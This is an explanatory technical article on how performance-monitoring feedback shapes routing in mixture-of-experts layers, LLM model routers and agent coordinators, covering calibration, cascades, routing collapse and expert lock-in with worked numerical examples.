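# Feedback from performance monitoring into routing in modular AI systems

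## Modules, routers and the loop between them

A modular AI system splits its work among several components, called modules. A router chooses which module handles each input, or how much weight each module's output gets. The modules may be small sub-networks inside one neural network, whole language models, or agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks. This design is usually meant to reduce computing costs. A system that runs only some of its modules on each input can have more modules for the same cost, and a cheap model can handle requests that do not need an expensive one.

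Many of these systems also contain a monitor, which measures how the modules perform. It may count the inputs each module receives (its load), score the answers or time them. When these measurements change the router, the system has a feedback loop, because the router's choices also affect what the monitor measures. This makes it hard to tell why a module receives most of the traffic. It may be the best module, or it may have received most of the traffic last month, leaving the monitor with few measurements of the others.

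### Three systems and one input for each

The smallest modules are the experts in a mixture of experts (MoE), a neural network layer with many expert sub-networks, of which a router activates a few for each token. A token is a fragment of text. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) gives "Hel" and "lo" as examples. Each token reaches the layer as a long list of numbers, which the router combines with a separate list for each expert to get one score per expert. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. With three experts and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A router that keeps the top two runs only those two experts on the token, multiplies their outputs by 0.67 and 0.24, and adds the results. Real layers have many more experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash,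 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 routed experts and sends each token to six of them, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) stresses the difference between MoE routers and routers that choose between whole models. An MoE router learns together with its experts and is invisible to the application that calls the model. A model router sits outside the models, between them and the application. Its purpose is to control cost, and the models it chooses from are priced and served separately, even if one company sells them all. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such router, tested with ten candidate models. If a user asks it to turn a list of addresses into a table, it converts the request into 424 numbers: 40 record features such as length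 and formatting cues, and 384 come from a small language model and encode the request's meaning. Before any candidate generates a response, the router uses these numbers to predict how well each would do.

The third system, described in *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), assigns tasks to agents. Planning agents first break a user's task into subtasks. In a travel problem, one subtask might be to add up the fares for three adults. The coordinator shortlists available agents based on how well their declared abilities match the subtask, their past success and their recent reliability. It then scores each agent on the list using six numbers, including current load, response time and reputation, and gives the subtask to the agent with the highest score.

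### One turn of the loop

OrcaRouter's loop is the easiest of the three to follow. When the address request arrives, the router scores each model. The score is the predicted reward plus a bonus that is larger when the router has little experience of that model on similar requests. The bonus encourages exploration, which means sending some inputs to modules that do not currently look best to learn how they perform. The model with the highest score writes the table.

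Bao and colleagues then compute the reward as quality minus 0.4 times cost minus 0.3 times response time, with cost and time expressed as fractions of a fixed budget. They make further deductions for failures such as malformed output. The quality score comes from an automatic check, a second model acting as judge, or the user. If the table scores 0.9 for quality, costs half the budget and takes a fifth of the allowed time, the reward is 0.9 − 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.64.

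The router then updates its estimate of only the model that did the work, which can change where it sends the next request. In the full system, this update is a regression over all 424 numbers. With a single feature that never varies, it reduces to something very close to an average. Suppose the chosen model had averaged 0.700 on nine earlier requests, and the prediction for its nearest rival was 0.697. The new reward lowers the chosen model's average to 0.694, so the rival is now ahead (leaving the bonus aside) and gets the next list of addresses. A reward of 0.80 would have raised the average to 0.710, and the first model would have kept the job with a wider lead.

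The other two systems use the same loop with different components. In an MoE layer, the loop runs during training. The measurement is the model's prediction error, which the training procedure uses to adjust both the router and the experts that took part. Symphony-Coord may run several attempts at a task and hold a vote on the final answer. Its reward combines valid completion, agreement with the winning answer, speed and, where labels exist, correctness. OrcaRouter keeps a separate estimate for each model, but Symphony-Coord uses one set of scoring weights for all agents, so an outcome from one agent also shifts the scores of the others.

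A router fixed at deployment breaks the feedback loop. OrcaRouter has a mode in which the estimates stay as they were at launch and the exploration bonus is off, so the same request keeps going to the same model however badly that model performs. Many language-model routers work like this. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, contrast classifiers that learn from past performance data with methods that keep updating during deployment. Some routers never learn at all. DeepSeek-V4 picks experts in its first few layers by applying a predefined formula to the token's ID, so no measurement can alter the choice (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

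A fixed router can still route different inputs differently, but it always applies the same rule. A mistake in the rule therefore neither gets worse nor corrects itself, and the router cannot adapt when a model deteriorates or users start asking for other things. Freezing the router's weights does not always break the feedback loop. Guan and colleagues freeze their selector for final testing, but an agent's current load is one of the six numbers used to calculate its score. If the load is updated during operation, sending work to an agent changes its next score even though the router has learned nothing.

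### Return or runaway

The rest of the subject depends on a few terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such loops. Two modules are enough to define these terms.

Suppose modules A and B are equally good and a router splits traffic 50/50 between them. By chance, 55 of the next 100 requests go to A. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. If the monitor tracks load and the router moves traffic away from the busier module, the router's response shrinks the deviation, which is negative feedback. If the monitor instead counts successful answers, A will probably have more of them simply because it handled more requests. A router that treats the larger count as a sign of quality will then send A even more traffic, enlarging the deviation through positive feedback.

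Gain is how much the router's settings change for a given measured deviation. With a gain of 0.5, a router that measures a five-point deviation moves traffic by two and a half points. Delay is the time between a routing choice and the arrival of its measured results at the router. The table gives A's percentage share of traffic over the four turns after the disturbance, assuming for simplicity that the router moves traffic in proportion to the deviation.

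| Response to the deviation | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback, gain 0.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Negative feedback, gain 1.5 | 55 | 47.5 | 51.3 | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| Negative feedback, gain 2.5 | 55 | 42.5 | 61.3 | 33.1 | 75.3 |
| Negative feedback, gain 1, measurement one turn old | 55 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Positive feedback, gain 0.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 61.3 | 66.9 | 75.3 |

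An equilibrium is a state that the loop does not change. An even split is an equilibrium in every row, because a deviation of zero calls for no correction. It is stable, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance, only for negative feedback with a gain of 0.5 or 1.5. At a gain of 2.5, each correction is in the right direction but overshoots by more than the original error, so the swings grow. The delayed router's gain would remove the deviation in a single turn if its measurement were current. Because the measurement is out of date, the router overshoots 50 and keeps cycling between 55 and 45.

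Positive feedback stops when one module receives all the traffic, or earlier if an opposing force grows strong enough. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) combines both forces in one rule for two experts. At each step, the chosen expert's score rises by a small amount, while all scores decay. The rise widens a lead and the decay narrows it, so whether a 55/45 split grows or shrinks depends on which is stronger.

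The even split in the example is a sensible target for interchangeable modules, but language models differ in price and ability, and a good router may well settle at 90/10. Elbakoury and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish model routing from ordinary load balancing, which spreads work over near-identical servers. Stability is also no evidence of quality, because a system can return after every disturbance to a split that favours the worse module.

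### What the loop reinforces

Positive feedback in a router can work through two quite different mechanisms, and they call for different remedies.

One mechanism, which can be called training reinforcement, changes the modules. During MoE training, an expert learns from the tokens it processes. It receives no direct training signal from tokens for which the router did not select it, as the equations in *Router Drift Control* (2026) show. An expert therefore improves when it is chosen, which is a reason to choose it again. Han and Zhong call this a "self-perpetuating cycle".

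The other mechanism, estimate reinforcement, changes only the router's estimates of the modules, not the modules themselves. OrcaRouter's candidate models do not improve by answering requests. The router receives a reward only for the model it chose, an arrangement known as bandit feedback, so it refines its estimate of that model and leaves its estimates of the others unchanged. If a good model gets a low estimate because of bad luck early on, that estimate can stay low for lack of new evidence, which the exploration bonus is meant to counter.

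Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, set up their equations so that a single number separates the two cases. In their model all the experts share one target, and each expert's output moves towards correcting the shared error at a speed equal to

η × (the expert's routing weight) × (the size of the error),

where η is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's. An expert with a routing weight of 0.9 thus learns nine times as fast as one with a weight of 0.1. Setting η to zero freezes the experts, and the routing weights go on moving by themselves. In real MoE training both processes run together, often at different speeds.

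The distinction matters most when checking whether a favoured module deserves its position. If the modules are frozen, operators can in principle run all of them on the same requests and compare the results, which will show whether the router's estimates were wrong. After training reinforcement, the same test would probably support the router's choice, because the favoured expert has become better. The test cannot show how good the neglected expert would now be if it had received an equal share of the data. Even a set of frozen modules can change between deployment periods, since the operators of a system like OrcaRouter can add, remove or update candidate models.

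### Three time scales

Feedback can reach a router at very different speeds, and one system may contain several loops at once.

The fastest feedback loop runs within a single request. In a cascade, as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, a small model answers first and a scoring step estimates the quality of the answer. If the estimate is too low, the system sends the request to a larger model. Unless the system also learns from the result, it applies the same rule to the next request.

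In slower loops, feedback takes effect between batches. MoE training adjusts the network after each batch of tokens, which held about 262,000 tokens in Han and Zhong's experiments. Some training procedures also use the batch's load counts to nudge tokens towards underused experts. A router that updates after every served request, as OrcaRouter can, also fits this timescale, with a batch size of one. Delay starts to matter at this timescale. For example, Symphony-Coord cannot compute its full reward until the vote is over, so it relies on older estimates to route any subtask in the meantime.

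In the slowest loop, engineers collect the records of a deployed router and use them to train its replacement. *Agentic Routing* (2026) describes such a scheme, in which each record pairs the choice of model with the success or failure that followed, the cost of recovery and the time taken. Commercial systems also learn from their own use; OpenAI describes the router in GPT-5 as "continuously trained on real signals", which include users switching models. Even a router whose weights are frozen while in service can be part of this loop, because its choices decide which model answers each logged request, and the next router learns from those logs.

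## The signals a monitor can send to a router

A router can measure load by counting, but quality is harder to measure. Most systems rely on one or more of five signals: the module's stated confidence, the probabilities of its tokens, agreement between repeated answers, a score from a second model, and a check against the correct answer. The signals differ in the resources they require and when they arrive. Moslem and Kelleher distinguish routing before generation, which can use only the request and facts about the models, from routing after generation, which can also use a module's response. Nearly all the signals below require a module to do some work first.

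### Five signals and their errors

Stated confidence is the simplest signal. The model is prompted for an answer and the probability that it is right, which adds a few tokens to the reply and works even on commercial models whose internals are hidden. The stated probabilities tend to be too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when prompted simply for a percentage. They do this whether or not the answer is right, so the percentage can't reliably separate good answers from bad ones.

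*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) found that in every model family, the larger model of a generation reported its confidence more accurately than the smaller one. The

 benchmark put 200 private four-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each, and graded the reports with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and reporting 25% each time earns 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The smaller models' worse scores are awkward for routing, because a system saves money by trusting the small model when it is right. The questions are deliberately tricky, and a quarter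 of them ask for facts that a model could hardly know, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary requests.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it generates, so collecting these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. The usual summary is their geometric mean, which *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses as a baseline. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.324, and the fourth root of that is about 0.75. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. But many commercial providers do not release token probabilities. The probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, so an answer can score lower because the model gave similar probabilities to "big" and "large", even when either word would be suitable.

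The evidence is mixed on which of these two signals is better. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence can beat token probabilities in some settings. *Binary Agreement* cites later work in which the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning was a poor signal, usually worse than their token probabilities. The later finding probably applies better to today's reasoning models, which are generally trained this way.

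Agreement between samples, also called self-consistency, can be measured without access to the model's internals. The system runs the same question through the model several times and computes the share of answers that match the most common one, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. Generating five answers takes about five times as much compute as generating one. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then gets a high agreement score.

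A verifier or judge is a second model that reads and scores the answer. This requires another model call per answer, and the judge has biases. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, gave 51,689 requests to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and had one of the four models judge all the answers. For two multiple-choice tests, they could also check the letter each model picked. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the judge gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% of those with a readable letter were correct. On the medical test MedQA, it gave full marks to 88.8%, although 83.3% were correct, apparently because it rewarded fluent medical prose. A router trained on these scores would undervalue the large model for general knowledge and overvalue it for medicine. Some of the disagreement comes from a length limit that cut off 65% of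 the MMLU responses.

Measured correctness is the most trustworthy signal where it exists. A program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code that the module wrote. Most live requests have no known solution, and the check also makes errors. In Garg and Sagtani's MMLU data, the program could not extract a letter from 12.4% of the smallest model's responses, compared with 5.4% of the largest model's. They excluded those responses, but a monitor that counted them as wrong would penalise the small model partly for its formatting. A single run is also a noisy measurement, because a module that solves a problem seven times in ten may fail on the run that is measured.

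### Calibration, and what a router does with a wrong number

A module is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of the answers it reports at 0.80, 80% should be right. The usual summary of how far a module falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

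ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose module A is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.90 confidence, while module B is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.75. Each module's answers all fall into one bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between its accuracy and its reported confidence, which is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B. A router that picks the module reporting higher confidence sends every request to A and gets 60% right, when sending them all to B would get 80% right.

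When a monitor checks outcomes, it finds that about 60 of A's first 100 answers are correct. Recalibration replaces A's reported 0.90 with the observed 0.60, which is below B's 0.75, so the traffic moves to B and accuracy rises to 80%. B's own outcomes then raise its figure to 0.80. This is negative feedback, since the size of A's error determines the size of the correction. It works here because the overrated module was the one in use. If B had reported 0.55, the router would have stayed with A even after the correction. Because the router receives outcomes only for the module it chooses, B's figure would then have stayed at 0.55 despite its 80% accuracy.

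A different monitor might treat A's report as proof of success and log each answer as 0.90 of a success. A's record would show 90 successes after 100 requests and 900 after 1,000, even though 400 of those 1,000 requests failed. The estimate stays at 0.90 while the evidence for it seems to grow. Exploration does not correct the error, because each trial of B is logged as only 0.75 of a success. The router therefore keeps favoring A, and any module that learned from its share of the traffic would be rewarded for overstating its confidence.

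Common recalibration methods can't make a constant confidence score vary, because they fit a curve that converts each reported confidence into observed accuracy. After the correction, A reports 0.60 for everything, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which of its answers are wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If A and B fail independently, at least one of them is right on 92% of requests (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), but the router needs a signal that varies between requests to do better than B's 80%.

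A lower ECE is also a weak reason to prefer one module's reports to another's. If two models always report 1.0, the more accurate one gets the lower ECE, although their reports are identical. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this distorts real comparisons. When models were compared only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the model that had seemed better calibrated often came out worse. Calibration measured on one kind of request may also not hold for another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the majority answer from several samples and averaged the confidence stated with it. The ECE was 17.6 percentage points on question types like those used in training and 30.5 on others. Training aimed at calibration cut these figures to 9.7 and 18.2, so a gap remained.

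A router in service seldom gets outcomes as clean as those in the example. In *LENS*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that the feedback a router collects varies in reliability because the system logs only some interactions, evaluations are imperfect, and old evidence goes stale. They argue that treating all feedback as equally precise can distort the estimates of the models and destabilise the routing. Their method also infers how reliable the feedback is, and averages over the possible values when choosing a model.

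Unreliable feedback can be given less weight, or a lower gain in control terms, so that it changes an estimate less. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.70, based on the equivalent of 20 good observations, and ten new reports average 0.90. At full weight, the reports raise the estimate to 0.77. If each counts as only a tenth of a good observation, they raise it to 0.71. Liu and colleagues found that LENS improved the trade-off between performance and cost across their benchmarks, most of all when the tasks or the models changed. However, discounting noisy evidence only addresses noise, and A's reports are steady at 0.90. Detecting that they are unreliable would require some outcomes to compare them with.

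### Cascades

A cascade sends a request on to the large model when confidence in the small model's answer falls below a threshold, so its savings depend on how often that happens. If the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large one costs 10, and 30% of requests escalate, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units, compared with 10 if every request went straight to the large model. The saving shrinks as more requests escalate and reaches zero at 90%.

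The right threshold depends on the expected loss from each option. Keeping the small model's answer risks an error, while escalating risks an error by the large model and adds its price, expressed on the same scale. If the large model is wrong 10% of the time and its price counts as a loss of 0.05, escalating loses 0.15 on average, so the system should keep any answer with at least a 0.85 chance of being right. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) proves that this rule is optimal when the small model is perfectly calibrated, and that otherwise the extra loss is at most the calibration error. That extra loss can be large, as with Module A. Its constant 0.90 is above the threshold, so the cascade never escalates and is wrong 40% of the time, whereas escalating would have lost 0.15 on average.

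*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested routing on educational assessments. It paired a small and a large model from each of three families and escalated to the large model when the small model's confidence was low. Compared with always using the large model, this cut cost by 76% for Claude, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini. The Gemini cascade saved the most but was the only one with a clear loss of quality. Its agreement with the reference scores fell by 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.042), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper attributes this to the small Gemini model's poor calibration. The thresholds were tuned on the same data that produced these figures, so a live system would probably do slightly worse.

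Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, measured how much cascades improve on the best single model for a given budget. In tests with eight models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of confidence score, two-model cascades raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Whether a third or fourth stage is worthwhile depends on the signal. In simulations with confidence scores that were good at separating the current model's right answers from its wrong ones, longer cascades helped on four of the five benchmarks. A score that mainly reflects how hard the question is for every model would be less useful, because it would trigger escalation when the next model is likely to fail too.

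The operator can set a target error rate instead of a threshold on the raw confidence value. For each request, *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses labelled examples to build a set of answers that cannot be ruled out at that error rate. The system accepts the answer if only one remains and escalates the request if there are several. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess what a confidence of 0.85 means for a particular model. The error rate is guaranteed only if live requests resemble the labelled examples, so the system needs fresh labels when the traffic changes.

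### How well routers predict success

Routing before any module answers is harder than using a cascade, because the router must predict success from the request. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same candidate models and data splits for each method. They compared the results with an oracle that chooses based on which models answered correctly. On average across the benchmarks, the five best methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other. One of the best methods was k-nearest neighbours, which simply looks up similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

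Part of that gap is luck that no router could exploit. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, an oracle with hindsight finds a correct answer 75% of the time, while a router choosing in advance gets 50%. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per model on one benchmark and used the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained. The check is incomplete because a model that is right six times in ten is counted as always right, but luck seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

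Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to routers mainly learning which models are good overall. Hard requests, which at most about a third of the candidate models could answer, made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall. Routers chose much the same models for these requests as for the rest, although the models that could answer them were spread more evenly across the pool. Raising the number of training requests from about 23,000 to 302,000 and using a larger text encoder tuned for routing improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average, leaving them 13 points below the oracle. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers evidence from the models' own attempts, such as partial answers.

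Commercial routers did no better. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 benchmark questions in eight categories, from coding to office work. The baseline ignored the question and chose at random between a cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and an expensive one, Claude Opus 5, with the odds set to match each router's average cost. All 14 settings scored below this baseline, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. Only the smallest gap was within the margin of error, and that router had been fitted to the researchers' own training data. Some routers did not have access to the newest models, but choosing at random between two models they did have still worked at least as well.

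The routers hardly responded to difficulty. In every setting, the rank correlation between a question's difficulty and the strength of the model it went to was at most 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues trace this partly to the usual goal of getting the most accuracy per dollar. They describe a model's chance of success with an S-shaped curve that depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty. If a strong model has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0, the strong model is 10 percentage points more likely to succeed on an easy question (difficulty −2), 46 points on a medium one (difficulty 1), and 10 points on a very hard one (difficulty 4). Escalating the hardest questions therefore gains little accuracy, because both models usually fail.

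The same goal favours using the strong model for questions it can answer briefly, since a correct short answer counts as much as a correct long one and costs less. Any router whose reward subtracts the actual cost of each answer, as OrcaRouter's does, should have this tendency. In five of the commercial settings, questions that needed longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, even though such questions are usually harder.

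Wang and colleagues also built a router that does send harder questions to the stronger model, but it did no better than the random baseline either. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so any router had very little to gain. Their results come from single-turn benchmark questions with one answer per model. Routing could gain more with a pool of more specialised models.

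Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, separated two predictions a router has to make: whether the low-compute option will fail, and which higher-compute option would then succeed. They ran 4,181 competition mathematics problems through four protocols, all using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The protocols were a direct answer, repeated self-correction, a planner-executor-reviewer team, and a group deliberation in which agents share and approve candidate answers.

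After the model gave its direct answer, the researchers asked it for the probability that the answer was correct. This probability predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.085, but it was much less useful for choosing a protocol. They measured its usefulness for that choice by average precision, on which a random ranking scores roughly the share of cases being looked for. The score was 0.77 for problems that at least one of the costlier protocols could rescue (36% of the total) and 0.10 for problems that only group deliberation could solve (4.2%). A score of 0.10 is better than chance here, but most of the problems flagged would not have been ones that only group deliberation could solve.

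The table gives results for 423 held-out problems. The confidence gate first prompts the model to estimate its chance of solving the problem. If the estimate is at least 70%, the gate accepts a direct answer. Otherwise, it uses self-correction.

| Policy | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
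| Group deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| gpt-oss-120b as router | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Confidence gate | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| Cheapest protocol that worked, chosen in hindsight | 92.4% | 101,100 |

Yang, Jiang and colleagues stress that the gate uses fewer tokens than the language-model router. But using self-correction on every problem (second row) solves half a point more than the gate with only about 6% more tokens, so information about when it might fail helped the gate very little here. The last row shows what a good choice among the token-heavy protocols could achieve, and none of the routers tested came near it.

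### Concentration without feedback

A router can send nearly all its traffic to one module without a self-reinforcing loop, though such a loop is an obvious suspect. Lai and Ye (2026), in *When Routing Collapses*, introduced the term "routing collapse" for one such pattern, in which routers default to the most expensive model as the user's budget rises, even when cheaper ones would be adequate. On RouterBench, a set of recorded answers from 11 models, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. An oracle that picks the cheapest adequate model used GPT-4 for less than 20% of requests.

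A revised version of the work, *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), traces the cause. For about 95% of RouterBench requests, models at different prices do equally well, so the router's choice depends on small differences in predicted score. Each score combines the model's average over all requests with an adjustment for the current request. If the adjustments are poor, the average determines the choice, and the router picks the strong model every time. The researchers tested this with artificial scores. Random noise alone led to the expensive model in half of the tied cases, as expected by chance. Adding a small bonus for generally stronger models raised that share to 79% on RouterBench, and assigning the same bonuses to models at random brought it back to about 50%.

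Trained routers behaved in the same way. A regression router preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of ties. The figure was 98.6% when its scores included only the model averages, and close to half when they included only the request-specific adjustments. A larger budget only makes the favoured model affordable; it does not create the preference. The proposed remedy, EquiRouter, trains the router to prefer the cheaper model when two are equally good. On RouterBench it matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of that model's cost, compared with 98% for the best rival. This saving is modest, and far below what the oracle results suggest is possible.

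Unbalanced training labels can produce a collapse in the opposite direction. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers to predict the cheapest Gemma 4 model that would earn full marks. In 79.3% of the training examples, this was the smallest model. All three routers learned to choose it almost every time, which gave them an accuracy of 79.3% to 79.4%, but they almost never identified a request that needed a larger one. Accuracy was still 79.3% when the researchers replaced the request features with random numbers and when, in a separate run, they shuffled the labels. The routers had therefore learned only which label was most common, despite their high accuracy. Giving rare labels more weight in training cut accuracy to 41.6%, but the router then found 55% of the requests that needed the largest model.

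*Breaking the Tie* (2026) points to a third cause, noise in labels that come from a single attempt at each request, and replaces those labels with success rates over groups of similar requests. This explanation may be compatible with Lai and colleagues' finding that noise has no preferred direction, though the two seem to conflict. Noisy labels make request-specific differences hard to learn, so the router's choices depend on the models' average performance, which does favor some models over others.

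In all three cases the researchers trained routers on fixed records that included every candidate model's result on each request. The routers' choices had no influence on the data, so feedback cannot have caused the concentration. Operators can run a similar test by training a fresh router on a sample of requests that every module has answered and seeing where it sends a second sample of the same kind. If one module already dominates, the labels or the training objective are enough to explain the concentration. Lai and colleagues also rule out unfamiliar requests as the main cause, because the pattern persisted when they tested routers on the same requests used for training.

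A feedback effect depends on the router's past choices, so operators can test for one by running two copies of the router on the same stream of requests. One copy updates from its own results, and the other updates from randomly assigned requests. If a module's share grows only in the first copy, the router's own choices are driving the growth. Operators can also restart the loop from different initial splits. A bias in the labels should favour the same module each time, whereas in a strong feedback loop the module that ends up with the most traffic can depend on which one got ahead early. Feedback is still possible if the same module comes out ahead every time, because a module with a small real advantage may do so from any reasonable start and then take far more of the traffic than that advantage justifies.

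## How favouring the chosen module leads to lock-in

Lock-in occurs when the router keeps favouring a module because it favoured that module before, whether or not the module is best. The feedback loop that causes lock-in appeared in the earliest mixtures of experts, and researchers initially saw the loop as an advantage.

### From useful pruning to wasted experts

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained groups of four or eight very simple networks, called experts, to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. The router initially gave every expert equal weight. Training then raised an expert's weight on an example whenever its error was below the weighted average. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of practically zero. The mixtures still classified 90% of the test examples correctly, the same as ordinary networks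 of similar size, and learned in about half as many passes through the data.

Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, described training reinforcement, though not by that name. They treated the disappearance of experts as pruning, which often removed more than half of the system's parameters. They thought this pruning partly explained why the mixtures coped well with new speakers. On a harder task with ten vowels, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of new speakers' vowels, compared with 23.3% for a single network.

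*Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) describes the same behaviour as a problem, because the experts that do best on the first few examples overpower the rest through this loop. Their early lead may simply come from lucky starting values.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports how much this harms a language model with 256 experts, four of which process each word. Without any balancing, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, so it handled more than a quarter of all words. The model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word (lower is better), was 39.8. Every version with a balancing term scored 35.6 or 35.7. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so without balancing the other 224 experts brought no improvement. The spread of the unbalanced loads suggests a similar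 number, since their standard deviation was 3.01 times their mean, which is as uneven as if 256 ÷ (1 + 3.01²) ≈ 25 experts had shared the work equally and the rest had done none.

The vowel task needed only two or three experts, so losing the others did no harm. The language task could have used all 256.

### Two experts and one equation

Kiselev's two-expert model shows when an early lead grows and when it fades. Each expert has a score, r₁ or r₂. The router divides the scores by a temperature T before applying softmax, so a higher temperature splits the tokens more evenly. If r₁ is greater than r₂ by 1, expert 1 gets 88% of the tokens at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2.

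The reinforcement parameter a sets how much an expert's score rises when it is chosen, and the forgetting parameter γ sets how fast both scores decay. Each score also drifts by a fixed amount, b₁ or b₂, which represents any advantage that expert has from outside the loop, such as data that happen to suit it.

If the steps are small, only their average effect matters. The router picks expert i in a share pᵢ of the steps, so the expert's score changes at the rate

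drᵢ/dt = a·pᵢ − γ·rᵢ + bᵢ.

The loads depend only on the difference between the scores, y = r₁ − r₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a(p₁ − p₂) − γy + h, where h = b₁ − b₂ is the net outside bias. For a softmax over two scores, p₁ − p₂ is exactly tanh(y/2T), an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The whole model is therefore

dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

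Suppose first that there is no outside bias. An even split (y = 0) is then always an equilibrium, but it is not always stable. For small x, tanh(x) is nearly x, so a small lead changes at the rate (a/2T − γ)y. If a is less than 2γT, forgetting removes the lead faster than reinforcement adds to it, and the router returns to balance. Since tanh(x) is less than x for all positive x, the same holds for large leads, so the even split is the only equilibrium.

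If a is greater than 2γT, a small lead grows until forgetting, which keeps increasing with y, balances the tanh term, which levels off. There are two such stable states, one with each expert in front, and which one the system reaches depends on chance. The change from one stable state to two as a passes 2γT is a pitchfork bifurcation.

With T = 1 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is a = 0.2. A 55/45 split corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2, which forgetting reduces at a rate of 0.020. At a = 0.1, reinforcement adds only 0.010, so the lead shrinks. At a = 0.3, it adds 0.030, and the lead grows until the score difference is near 2.58 and the loads are about 93% and 7%. The table gives the final loads for other values of a.

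| Reinforcement a | Final loads |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.20 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.21 | 69% and 31% |
| 0.25 | 86% and 14% |
| 0.30 | 93% and 7% |
| 0.40 | 98% and 2% |

The imbalance grows fastest just past the threshold, where a 5% increase in reinforcement moves the loads from even to 69/31. An operator who raised reinforcement gradually would get little warning from the loads.

### More than two experts

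For N experts, Kiselev finds that the even split stops being stable at a = NγT. Each expert starts with a share of 1/N, so a small lead needs more reinforcement to grow when there are more experts. With eight experts and the same T and γ, the threshold is 0.8.

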